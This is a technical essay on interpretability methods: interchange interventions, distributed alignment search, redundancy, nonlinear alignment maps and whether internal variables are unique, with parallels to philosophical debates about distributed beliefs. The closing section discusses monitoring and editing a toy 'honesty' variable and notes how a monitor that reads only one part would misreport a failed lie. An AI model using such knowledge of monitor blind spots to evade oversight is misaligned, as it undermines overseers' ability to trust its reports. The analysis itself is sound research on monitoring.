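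*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead compares interventions at a target token position with interventions at the next position, which serves as a control. Both shifted the model's states by similar amounts, but only those at the target position had the expected effect on its stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a hidden pathway specific to the target position could still be responsible. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a stricter test by modifying real models to include pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. Researchers then know which interventions are pernicious and can score how well a detector identifies them.

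Even if the search found the same direction every time, that wouldn't show that the direction belongs to the network. *Parasite Features* argues that an alignment can be perfectly identifiable, meaning that only one alignment fits the evidence, and still work by linking two different directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output.

### When redundancy hides a site that the network uses

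The checks so far treat whole-state patching as a measure of what a site contributes. But in a redundant network, a site can carry the variable and still have no measurable effect when patched, because other parts compensate. Makelov and colleagues note in a footnote that overwriting a feature may change nothing if the network represents it elsewhere or has a backup.

The table compares an unused neuron with three parts that carry x and that the network uses. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = −1. "Added effect" is the further change in output when a researcher swaps the site together with one other part.

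| Site | Effect alone | Largest added effect with one other part | Swap that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron that holds x but that the output ignores | None | None | None |
| One of three copies in a majority vote | None | Full | The site and one other copy |
| One of five copies in a majority vote | None | None | The site and two other copies |
| A main part M with an error-correcting backup, B = x − M | None | Full | M and B |

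Patching the whole state of one site gives the same result in every row. Tanyel and Ayvaz's best context adds at most one other region of the same layer, so it would detect a copy if the layer held three copies but not if it held five. It would also miss the main part M, whose backup must come later in the network. Some of the 4,300 sites where only DAS had an effect could therefore be ones the network uses.

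The effect of patching a learned subspace can be misleading even at a site that carries the variable. Suppose three copies of x vote by adding their values, and the output is the sign of the total. The first copy's site also contains a neuron E = 4x that later layers ignore. If x is 1 in the original input and −1 in the source input, swapping the whole site changes the votes from (1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1), so the output stays positive. Patching only along the direction halfway between the copy's axis and E's axis moves the copy from 1 to −4, so the total becomes −4 + 1 + 1 = −2 and the output turns negative. A search that learns this direction has found an effect that the network never produces through this site.

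Redundancy also makes unnatural states harder to avoid, because swapping only one copy makes the copies inconsistent with each other, and no input produces that state. Rejecting every such state would rule out all tests of individual copies. Swapping every copy at once avoids the inconsistency, which is a reason to test a suspected group together before deciding that its members are unused.

Joint tests also need care, because the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between components grow as the patched activations move further from the original ones. It makes sense to patch the whole states of the suspected group first, including any later backups, and to look for a smaller subspace only if this patching has an effect. For the block in layer 8 of GPT-2, the −8 percent from whole-state patching doesn't rule out a backup, but the learned direction isn't evidence for one,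 because the same search also succeeded in a block with random weights.

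## Four senses in which an internal variable could be unique

Even when a learned subspace clearly belongs to the network, it may not be the only correct location for a variable. The adding network with hidden neurons H1 = x, H2 = y and H3 = z fits an algorithm that first computes S = x + y, with {H1, H2} as the cell for S. It fits an algorithm that first computes T = y + z equally well, with {H2, H3} as the cell for T. For example, with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), swapping in the source values of H2 and H3 gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, as the second algorithm requires. Each algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap on its own cell. The network holds each number only once, so redundancy does not explain why both algorithms fit.

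Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine a single value for it. An explanation of a network is identifiable in the same sense if the evidence rules out its rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sensibly allows explanations to differ by symmetries that researchers have agreed to ignore, such as rotations.

A claim that a variable is unique can be about its site, its subspace, its cell and value map, or the algorithm it belongs to. For each sense, the table gives a counterexample that involves no parallel copies or backups, and a difference that is only redescription.

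| What might be unique | Counterexample | Mere redescription |
|---|---|---|
| Site | V1 passes x on to V2, and swapping either one gives the source's output | Renumbering the neurons in a layer |
| Subspace | H1 = x, H2 = 0 and the output is H1 + H2; swapping along H1's axis or along the diagonal gives the source's output | Choosing other axes inside the same subspace |
| Cell and value map | The values of four city neurons can stand for a city or for a country | Writing 0 for "true" and 1 for "false" |
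| Algorithm | Adding x and y first, or y and z first | Storing x + y + 1 and subtracting 1 later |

Rotating the axes inside a subspace makes no difference because an interchange replaces everything in the subspace. For example, replacing a and b has the same result as replacing a + b and a − b. The diagonal in the table is a different subspace. An interchange on it gives the source's output through a state that no input produces, as with the halfway direction in Makelov and colleagues' example.

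The algorithm and the cell together determine the value of every activation pattern that some input produces, so value maps leave less freedom than one might expect. Reading "country" instead of "city" therefore also means choosing a coarser algorithm. The choice of cell can be freer. In the majority-vote network, for example, any two of the three copies would do, although this depends on the network's redundancy.

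*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each high-level variable, which is why constructive abstraction also requires an alignment. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment need not be unique, even for a fixed network and algorithm.

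### Counting explanations in tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is in networks that nobody designed as counterexamples. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

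They first tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all, not counting those that differed only by exchanging the labels 0 and 1.

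They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, and together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting any that a more extensive mapping already covered.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

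The 45,500 explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because fitting a neuron's activations is an easier test than surviving an interchange. A made-up XOR network with inputs p and q shows the difference:

h1 = ReLU(p + q), h2 = ReLU(2(p + q) − 1), Y = 3h1 − 2h2,

where the answer is "true" if Y is above 0.5.

| Inputs that are true | h1 | h2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
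| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One could interpret h1 as "p or q" (at least 1) and h2 as "p and q" (equal to 3), so that the answer is "h1 and not h2". One could also interpret h1 as "p and q" (equal to 2) and h2 as "p or q" (at least 1), so that the answer is "h2 and not h1". Both interpretations fit every ordinary run. But if h1 from a source with two true inputs replaces h1 in a base with one, the network computes Y = 6 − 2 = 4, which means "true". The answer should be "true" if h1 is "or" and "false" if h1 is "and", so the interchange rules out the second interpretation. Some of the 45,500 might fail in the same way. The 159 mappings had already passed interchange tests, so they are much better evidence that explanations are not unique.

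Spare capacity probably accounts for part of these numbers. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of one size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each added task, up to four. They didn't measure how many of the explanations came from redundant pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes most of the ambiguity in causal methods to overdetermination and recommends a richer set of interventions. This works for the "or" network with two copies, but it can't show whether the adding network computes x + y or y + z, because both algorithms pass every interchange on their cells.

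We can't choose between the two algorithms by preferring the simpler one either, since they are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### What an unrestricted map can do

The definition of a distributed interchange allows any invertible change of coordinates, though researchers normally use rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this change of coordinates an alignment map and ask what happens if it can be anything at all. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a distributed abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

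- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer is injective on inputs, which means that different inputs always produce different states.
- Each layer is surjective on outputs, which means that for every possible answer, some state of the layer produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, with at least one to spare in every layer.
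- The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose that a network adds x, y and z, and that an odd algorithm proposed for it computes D = x − y and then outputs D + 2y + z. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (9, 5, 6). With D = 4 from the source, the algorithm outputs 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. A suitable map can make the network output 11 too, even if the network never subtracts anything.

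1. The layer's state determines the input, so the map can write a code for the whole input into each coordinate separately. A single real number has enough room for this because the inputs are countable.
2. The interchange places the code for (9, 5, 6) in D's coordinate and leaves the code for (1, 2, 3) in the others. No input produces this combination.
3. The map must translate the combination back into some state of the layer, but nothing restricts the choice. The proof picks an unused state that makes the network output 11, which exists because the layer is surjective on outputs.

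The subtraction happens during construction of the map, which is in effect a lookup table for the algorithm. A perfect IIA under such a map is therefore no evidence about D.

The conditions on the layers are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are almost certainly injective, if one ignores rounding. Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, which would violate the surjectivity condition, but earlier work found this to be rare in practice.

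A proof that a map exists doesn't show that gradient descent can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps, using invertible neural networks. On the equality task from the original DAS experiments, rotations again did much worse in the third layer than in the first. Nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the evidence that the two equality variables belonged to the early layers. The nonlinear maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even in a network with random weights. Accuracy for the identity of the first object stayed near 50 percent, apparently because the maps were too small to extract it.

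The language model experiments used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence names the two people in the same order as the first. Only the two largest models learned the task, but untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100 percent with a nonlinear map at the middle layer. The theorem doesn't cover this result because it assumes that the network solves the task.

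In the largest model, the most complex map had a nearly perfect score at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The score for rotations rose roughly as the model's performance did. One would expect this if rotations measured something the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

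The nonlinear maps failed one of Sutter and colleagues' tests, with low IIA on sentences containing names that had not appeared in the maps' training. A map that had isolated the order of the names should work for any names, so the failure suggests that these maps had instead learned facts about particular names.

### Why rotations escape the theorem

The proof depends on being free to decide, in step 3, what an unfamiliar combination of coordinates means. A rotation doesn't allow this. Once the researcher has chosen a subspace, the state after the swap is the base state plus the part of the difference between source and base that lies in that subspace, and the network determines whether that state produces the required output.

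This protection rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode each variable in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against it, including work showing that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle poses little difficulty for DAS, because it lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. Two variables that share the same dimensions are a harder case.

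Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on the equality task. One of their models computes L, whether the left pair matches, and F, the final answer, and only F determines the output. Each variable is 1 for a match or "true" and −1 for a mismatch or "false". If R records whether the right pair matches, then F = L × R, so R = L × F. An invertible change of variables can therefore replace (L, F) with (L, R), which gives a model that compares the left and right results to reach its answer.

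No rotation of L and F can do this. Suppose both pairs match in the base and neither does in the source.

| | L | F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Required when R comes from the source | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rotation, best single direction | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| Rotation, whole state | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change of variables to L and R | 1 | −1 | −1 |

This may be how nonlinear maps succeeded in the third layer of the equality network. If the layer still held one pair's result alongside the final answer, a nonlinear map could compute the other pair's result from those two values.

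It is hard to say whether R is "really" a variable of the model. L has no effect on the output in the original variables, but in the new ones, changing L while holding R fixed reverses the answer, because F has to change too. So whether the model uses L depends on which interventions count as changing only one variable. The two descriptions contain the same information, neither is coarser, and neither stores anything twice.

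Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Using only linear maps could miss variables that a network uses, but with arbitrary maps researchers can find variables everywhere. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise, and recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

Even linear maps can mislead. In one experiment in *Parasite Features*, combining a rotation with a further linear map let a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone reduced this risk but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

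### The realist answer

A realist about algorithms thinks that which algorithm a network implements doesn't depend on what researchers find convenient. Philosophers of mind debated a similar problem long before DAS. An early proposal held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal structure as the computation, and Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make that requirement precise. They accept that lax rules about mappings would allow too many claims about what a system represents, and suggest judging the rules by how well the resulting explanations generalize and predict.

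This is a good answer to the lookup tables. The map for the indirect object task reached 100 percent in an untrained model but failed on new names, so a realist can reject that map without assuming that networks represent everything linearly.

The realist can also reasonably reply that the adding network's two algorithms don't conflict. Each predicts exactly how the network responds to swaps, and both are coarser versions of a description that keeps x, y and z separate until the end. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network adds x and y before it adds z. Some of the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted as incompatible may be compatible in this way, although their searches held the type of explanation fixed to exclude harmless differences in detail.

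The example with L, F and R is harder because changing the variables there changes which quantities are causes. A realist needs a reason to favour one set of variables. Within a feed-forward block, the neurons are a plausible choice because they form a privileged basis, but the residual stream has no privileged basis.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, realism doesn't remove the need for identifiability, because a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. The paper proposes that researchers state which interventions they want to predict, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. Which explanation is best is then an objective matter, and researchers should report all of them if several tie. This seems right, and most realists could accept it, but it makes any claim of uniqueness relative to those choices. Méloux and colleagues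 compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

### Variables that exist on only some inputs

A variable could also be present in a network on some inputs and absent on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, and used DAS on the whole residual stream of each layer. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 only the total remained. Between those layers, x + y was the most accurate of the three partial sums, but none fitted perfectly.

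The total had an IIA of 100 percent in every layer, even those before the model had added anything. A subspace that carries all three numbers passes this test, just as the pair of words in BERT passed the test for entailment. The same early layers of a real language model support both "x" and "x + y + z" as variables, and redundancy is not the reason.

To describe the middle layers, Pîslar and colleagues combine several algorithms into one model, each applied to a different share of the inputs. For example, a combined model might compute x + y first when x is at most 3, compute y + z first when x is 4 to 6, and compute the total directly when x is larger. An algorithm's variables have no value on inputs assigned to another algorithm. They measure the combined model's IIA and its strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm with a real intermediate step. A model that computes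 the total directly for every input has perfect IIA but zero strength.

Combining algorithms helped most when the required accuracy was high. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm in the comparison covered more than about half the inputs with an IIA of 100 percent. One combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent. When an IIA of 80 percent was enough, single algorithms also covered all the inputs. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because a greedy search assigned inputs to algorithms based on which swaps had worked.

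Li and colleagues deal with this problem by training a classifier to predict which unseen inputs an explanation will fit. They connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs are connected. From the groups in their logic task, they conclude that GPT-2 small computes the answer as "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". The evidence for "A and B" is strong, but it doesn't by itself exclude "A or C", since two algorithms can both pass the swap tests on the same network.

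They also studied how Gemma 2 2B answers questions about a list of ten statements, such as who filled a particular cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24 percent of input pairs, but they worked well when the statement was one of the first three or the last. On unseen inputs, selecting cases by position alone gave an IIA of 90 percent, and selecting them by features from a sparse autoencoder gave 98 percent. This success on unseen inputs makes it unlikely that the cases where swaps worked were just a lucky selection. For statements in the middle of the list, the model must rely at least partly on something other than position.

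A high score within a group can also be weak evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues examined a subspace that was supposed to carry the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace that carried nothing would also pass. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed, and Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. The position variable is a better candidate for a variable that exists on only some inputs, because its group contains several positions and a successful swap has to change the answer.

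## The argument from redundancy against a unique internal variable

In the majority-vote network with three copies of X, swapping a single copy never changes the output. Someone could conclude that the network has no internal variable for X at all:

1. A network has a unique variable for a concept only if it has one part whose change alone changes the behaviour.
2. A redundant network has no such part.
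3. So a redundant network has no unique variable for the concept.

Changing all three copies together does change the output, so premise 2 is true only if a "part" is a single copy. Premise 1 then requires the variable to fit inside a single copy. This is the narrowest form of the localist assumption, in which each variable corresponds to one element.

Causal abstraction has no such requirement, since a cell can contain any number of parts. Geiger and colleagues also define a broader kind of intervention, which modifies a neuron's existing mechanism instead of replacing it. Under their definition, a variable need not correspond to a set of neurons at all.

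Premise 1 would also rule out variables in networks without redundancy. In the network that classifies cities as French or German, swapping all four neurons turns "Germany" into "France", but swapping a single neuron never does.

Premise 2 is true of the majority vote but rarely of language models, where most components that matter make some measurable difference on their own. Mueller points out that networks may encode some kinds of concept more redundantly than others. A researcher who tests components one at a time would then systematically miss the kinds encoded more redundantly.

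### Beliefs in a distributed network

Philosophers had a similar dispute about beliefs in the 1990s. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work that way.

On their account, common sense treats beliefs and desires as functionally discrete. A person can lose one belief and keep the rest, and one belief can produce an action while another stays idle. In their example, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to make her go. According to common sense, there is a fact about which desire moved her. She may have gone only to see her assistant, even if she would otherwise have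 gone for the e-mail.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units to judge sixteen statements as true or false, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs". Each weight helped store many statements, and every answer depended on many weights. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored form of one particular statement helped cause an answer. When they trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no identifiable part stored the extra statement.

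Their argument relies on distribution, not redundancy. Alice's case is itself one of preemption. By common sense she has two desires, even though removing either would have left her behaviour unchanged, so premise 1 conflicts with common sense too.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, replied with a counterexample. They took the argument to assume that when the nodes and connections that encode one representation are active, so is every other representation encoded in them.

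A made-up network with two weights, simpler than theirs, shows how this assumption can fail. The network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With the weights (2, 1), it answers 3 to the question (1, 1) and 1 to the question (1, −1). The weights can be written as a sum of two patterns, one for each fact:

(2, 1) = 3 × (½, ½) + 1 × (½, −½).

Both weights contribute to both answers, but the first fact can still be removed without losing the second. On the first question, (1, 1), the second pattern contributes ½ − ½ = 0, so it does not affect the answer. Subtracting the first pattern leaves the weights (½, −½), which give 0 for the first question and still give 1 for the second.

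Ramsey answered that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is both truly distributed and truly causally discrete. One could object to the two-weight network in the same way, since each fact lies along a single direction. But whether a fact counts as distributed depends on the choice of coordinates. Each fact here is both spread over the two weights and confined to one direction.

The example is easy because the directions for the two questions are at right angles. If a simple network of this kind stored more facts than it had dimensions, their directions could not all be at right angles, and removing one fact would disturb others.

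Distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't settle the dispute about beliefs, because it finds patterns of activation that last for a single run. Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected activation patterns as candidates for beliefs, since people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Dennett and Heil argued that common sense requires much less discrete structure than Ramsey and colleagues supposed.

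Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the many possible networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of weights and units could describe. Ramsey later came closer to Forster and Saidel's view on the related question of whether such beliefs can support general laws. Causal abstraction offers one way to say what the networks share, since the same high-level model can describe all of them under different alignments.

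### Overdetermined behaviour

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends the view that language models use internal representations and discusses redundancy. Like Mueller, Yetman holds that a part can have a causal role even if changing it alone leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Yetman's example is a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Anyone who accepts this view of causal roles has to reject premise 1.

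Yetman compares rerunning a model to having a time machine. We could go back and prevent the grease fire, then go back again and prevent the lightning instead. If the house burned down both times, we would learn that its destruction was overdetermined.

This conclusion requires one more test. If the house still burns down without the lightning, and still burns down without the grease fire, faulty wiring may have been enough to destroy it by itself. Similarly, removing two irrelevant neurons one at a time leaves a network's behaviour unchanged both times. The researcher therefore also has to remove both candidates in the same run, though even that doesn't distinguish copies from backups.

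Yetman adds that overdetermination doesn't prevent explanation. A beaver may build a dam both because the sound of running water triggers an instinct and because it imitates other beavers, and these two causes together explain the dam. This is a good reply to the claim that redundancy leaves a model without representations. But it doesn't show that the model has a unique internal variable, because the beaver's behaviour has two causes.

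### When the copies disagree

Redundant parts can agree on every ordinary input and still come apart when someone edits one of them or an unusual input arrives. This allows a stronger argument:

1. A single variable has exactly one value in every state of the network.
2. Redundant parts can take different values.
3. In some of the resulting states, no fact about the network settles which value the supposed single variable has.
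4. So in such a network, the parts are not a single variable.

A made-up network judges speakers in short stories. Part A is 1 if what the speaker says is true, and part B is 1 if the speaker believes it. In the training stories, speakers either knowingly tell the truth or knowingly say something false, so A and B always agree. A researcher could reasonably call both "honest".

The network outputs a label for each speaker and a decision on whether to warn the reader. The table compares two ways its later layers could use A and B. In the pooled version, both outputs depend on whether at least one of A and B is 1. In the split version, the label depends on A and the warning on B.

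| Speaker | A | B | Pooled network | Split network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth knowingly | 1 | 1 | "Honest", no warning | "Honest", no warning |
| Lies successfully | 0 | 0 | "Dishonest", warning | "Dishonest", warning |
| Makes an honest mistake | 0 | 1 | "Honest", no warning | "Dishonest", no warning |
| Tries to lie but says something true | 1 | 0 | "Honest", no warning | "Honest", warning |

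Only the first two kinds of speaker appear in training, and the two networks treat them identically. The networks differ on the honest mistake. In the pooled network, the state (0, 1) has the same effects as (1, 1), so the merged variable is definitely 1. This meets the abstract invariance condition.

In the split network, a value of 1 would require the label "honest", and a value of 0 would require a warning. On an honest mistake the network produces neither, so no yes-or-no variable fits, even though we know everything about how the network works. A variable with a separate value for each mixed state would fit, but it would just be the pair (A, B) under one name. Premise 3 is therefore true of the split network and false of the pooled one.

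An edit can create the same problem even when the story is ordinary. If someone sets A to 0 while the network reads about a truthful speaker, the parts are again in the state (0, 1).

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows that training data can completely hide such a difference. The task uses images of handwritten digits, and the answer should depend on which digits are 5 or larger. In the training images, colour gives the same information as shape. Image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when researchers recoloured a digit, or replaced a digit below 5 with one that was 5 or larger or vice versa, the networks gave unintended answers half the time because they had learned to use colour. Since these networks ignored shape, they don't show how a network combines two pathways.

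Language models may have something closer to the split or pooled arrangement. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that models encode whether an answer is truthful through two pathways. One depends on information that flows from the question to the answer, and the other uses evidence in the answer itself. Because the pathways use different sources, they could plausibly disagree on some inputs.

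Disagreements about truth are likely to appear in negated sentences. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that the encoding of truth is generally robust for common facts, but that its subspace can shift when a sentence contains a negation. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were 72 to 97 percent accurate on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

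### Three answers

#### One variable, defined over normal operation

We could reject the first premise and say that "honest" has a value only when A and B agree. Other sciences have variables with limited domains. A box of gas has no single temperature when a partition divides it into a hot half and a cold half, but it does have one when both halves are equally hot.

Sutter and colleagues formalize this restriction by allowing researchers to set a variable only to values that some input, or another intervention of the same restricted kind, could produce. Forster and Saidel made a related point about the mind at the end of their paper, suggesting that common-sense psychology and neural network models are complementary theories that have different limitations but overlap in a domain of "normal" psychology.

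Deciding what counts as normal is difficult because an abstraction's score depends on which inputs and interventions the researcher includes. Suppose 1 percent of the stories that the split network reads contain an honest mistake or a failed lie. A researcher proposes an algorithm with a single variable, "honest", which is 1 when the speaker's statement is true, and tests it by swapping A and B together. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 percent if it counts only the label. If it counts both outputs, it is still 99 percent, even though the algorithm gets the warning wrong on every source story where A and B disagree.

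*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that earlier measures of abstraction error typically vary the interventions but keep the environment fixed. It proposes combining the error over several environments as well. This would expose the problem in the split network if at least one environment contained enough stories on which A and B disagree.

#### Several variables that happen to agree

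This answer fits the split network well. A and B have different causes and different effects, and "honest" was only a name for what they had in common in training. Yetman's conditions for a representation also allow this answer, because two copies could each meet them. The conditions require a state to carry usable information about a feature, enable robust behaviour related to that feature, and have a causal role in that behaviour.

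A sensible standard would count two parts of a network as separate variables if some realistic input makes them represent different values, or if some output depends on one and not the other. It can't be enough that an experimenter can set them to different values, because experimenters can do this to any two neurons. By that weaker standard, the roughly 200 neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose between "is" and "are" would be 200 variables for one grammatical distinction.

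The pooled network meets the first of these conditions because an honest mistake separates A from B, so a detailed description of the network has two variables. A coarser description can still have one, just as a network can represent x and y separately and also have a variable for their sum.

#### One variable with a rule for combining its parts

In the pooled network, the rule is "A or B". Other networks might use a majority vote or an average. This answer is attractive mainly because the variable has a value in every state, including states that only an edit can produce, so it satisfies even the strict first premise.

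But a rule is easy to find if the researcher looks at only one output. In the split network, the rule "honest = A" works perfectly for the label, and only the warning shows that it is wrong. The rule may also depend on context. A network could rely on A for news and on B for personal stories, and then A and B alone would not determine the variable's value.

A rule can also be correct without matching the concept. When a speaker tries to lie but accidentally says something true, the pooled network's variable is 1, although few people would call that speaker honest. The network does have a single variable, but "true or sincere" would be a better name for it.

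### Experiments that separate the answers

A researcher can test whether A and B act as one variable with a combining rule or as several variables by setting them to all four combinations in many stories and recording every output that depends on either part. A single yes-or-no variable with a combining rule fits if the mixed states always behave like one of the two ordinary states, but not if a mixed state behaves like "honest" for one output and "dishonest" for another.

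Real activations are continuous, so the researcher would also have to vary one part gradually while holding the other fixed, as the dose experiments did with core neurons. The researcher can fit the rule to the label and then test it on the warning, to guard against a rule that works for only one output.

Setting the parts by hand can also create states that no input produces, which may activate hidden pathways. Stories that naturally contain honest mistakes and failed lies avoid this problem. If the network responds to these stories as it does to the artificial combinations, the evidence is much stronger.

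None of this can refute the first answer, which makes no prediction about what happens when the parts disagree. The relevant evidence for that answer is how often they disagree in actual use. If 10,000 randomly chosen texts contain no disagreement, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.03 percent for texts of the same kind. This bound does not apply to texts that someone deliberately finds to make the parts disagree.

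### Monitoring and editing a concept

| Answer | To monitor the concept | To edit the concept |
|---|---|---|
| One variable in normal operation | Read one part, and check it against the others to detect abnormal inputs | Replace all the parts together, with values from one real run |
| Several variables | Report each part separately | Change each part that affects the outputs in question |
| One variable with a rule | Apply the rule to all the parts, or read a later site that combines them | Change enough parts to change the result of the rule |

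For monitoring, the choice matters most when someone is trying to deceive. A monitor that reads only A would report "honest" on a failed lie, even though B shows that the speaker does not believe the statement. Averaging A and B would give 0.5 for both a failed lie and an honest mistake, which looks like uncertainty, so the monitor needs separate readings to tell them apart.

A monitor also has to track what the model will do, and reading an internal variable accurately may not be enough for this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* cites evidence that intervening on the encoding of truth makes a model's statements more truthful, but also that the model's predictions sometimes disagree with the encoding.

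The same incomplete edit can fail differently in the two networks. Suppose a developer wants the network to treat a truthful speaker as dishonest and sets only A to 0. The pooled network's outputs don't change. The split network changes its label but still gives no warning. Setting both parts to 0 has the intended effect in both networks.

The number of parts that have to change can also depend on the direction of the edit. In the pooled network, turning "honest" into "dishonest" requires changing both parts, but the reverse requires changing only one. With a majority vote among three copies, changing two is enough in either direction. But the third copy still holds the old value, so the old behaviour would return if later training restored just one of the edited copies.
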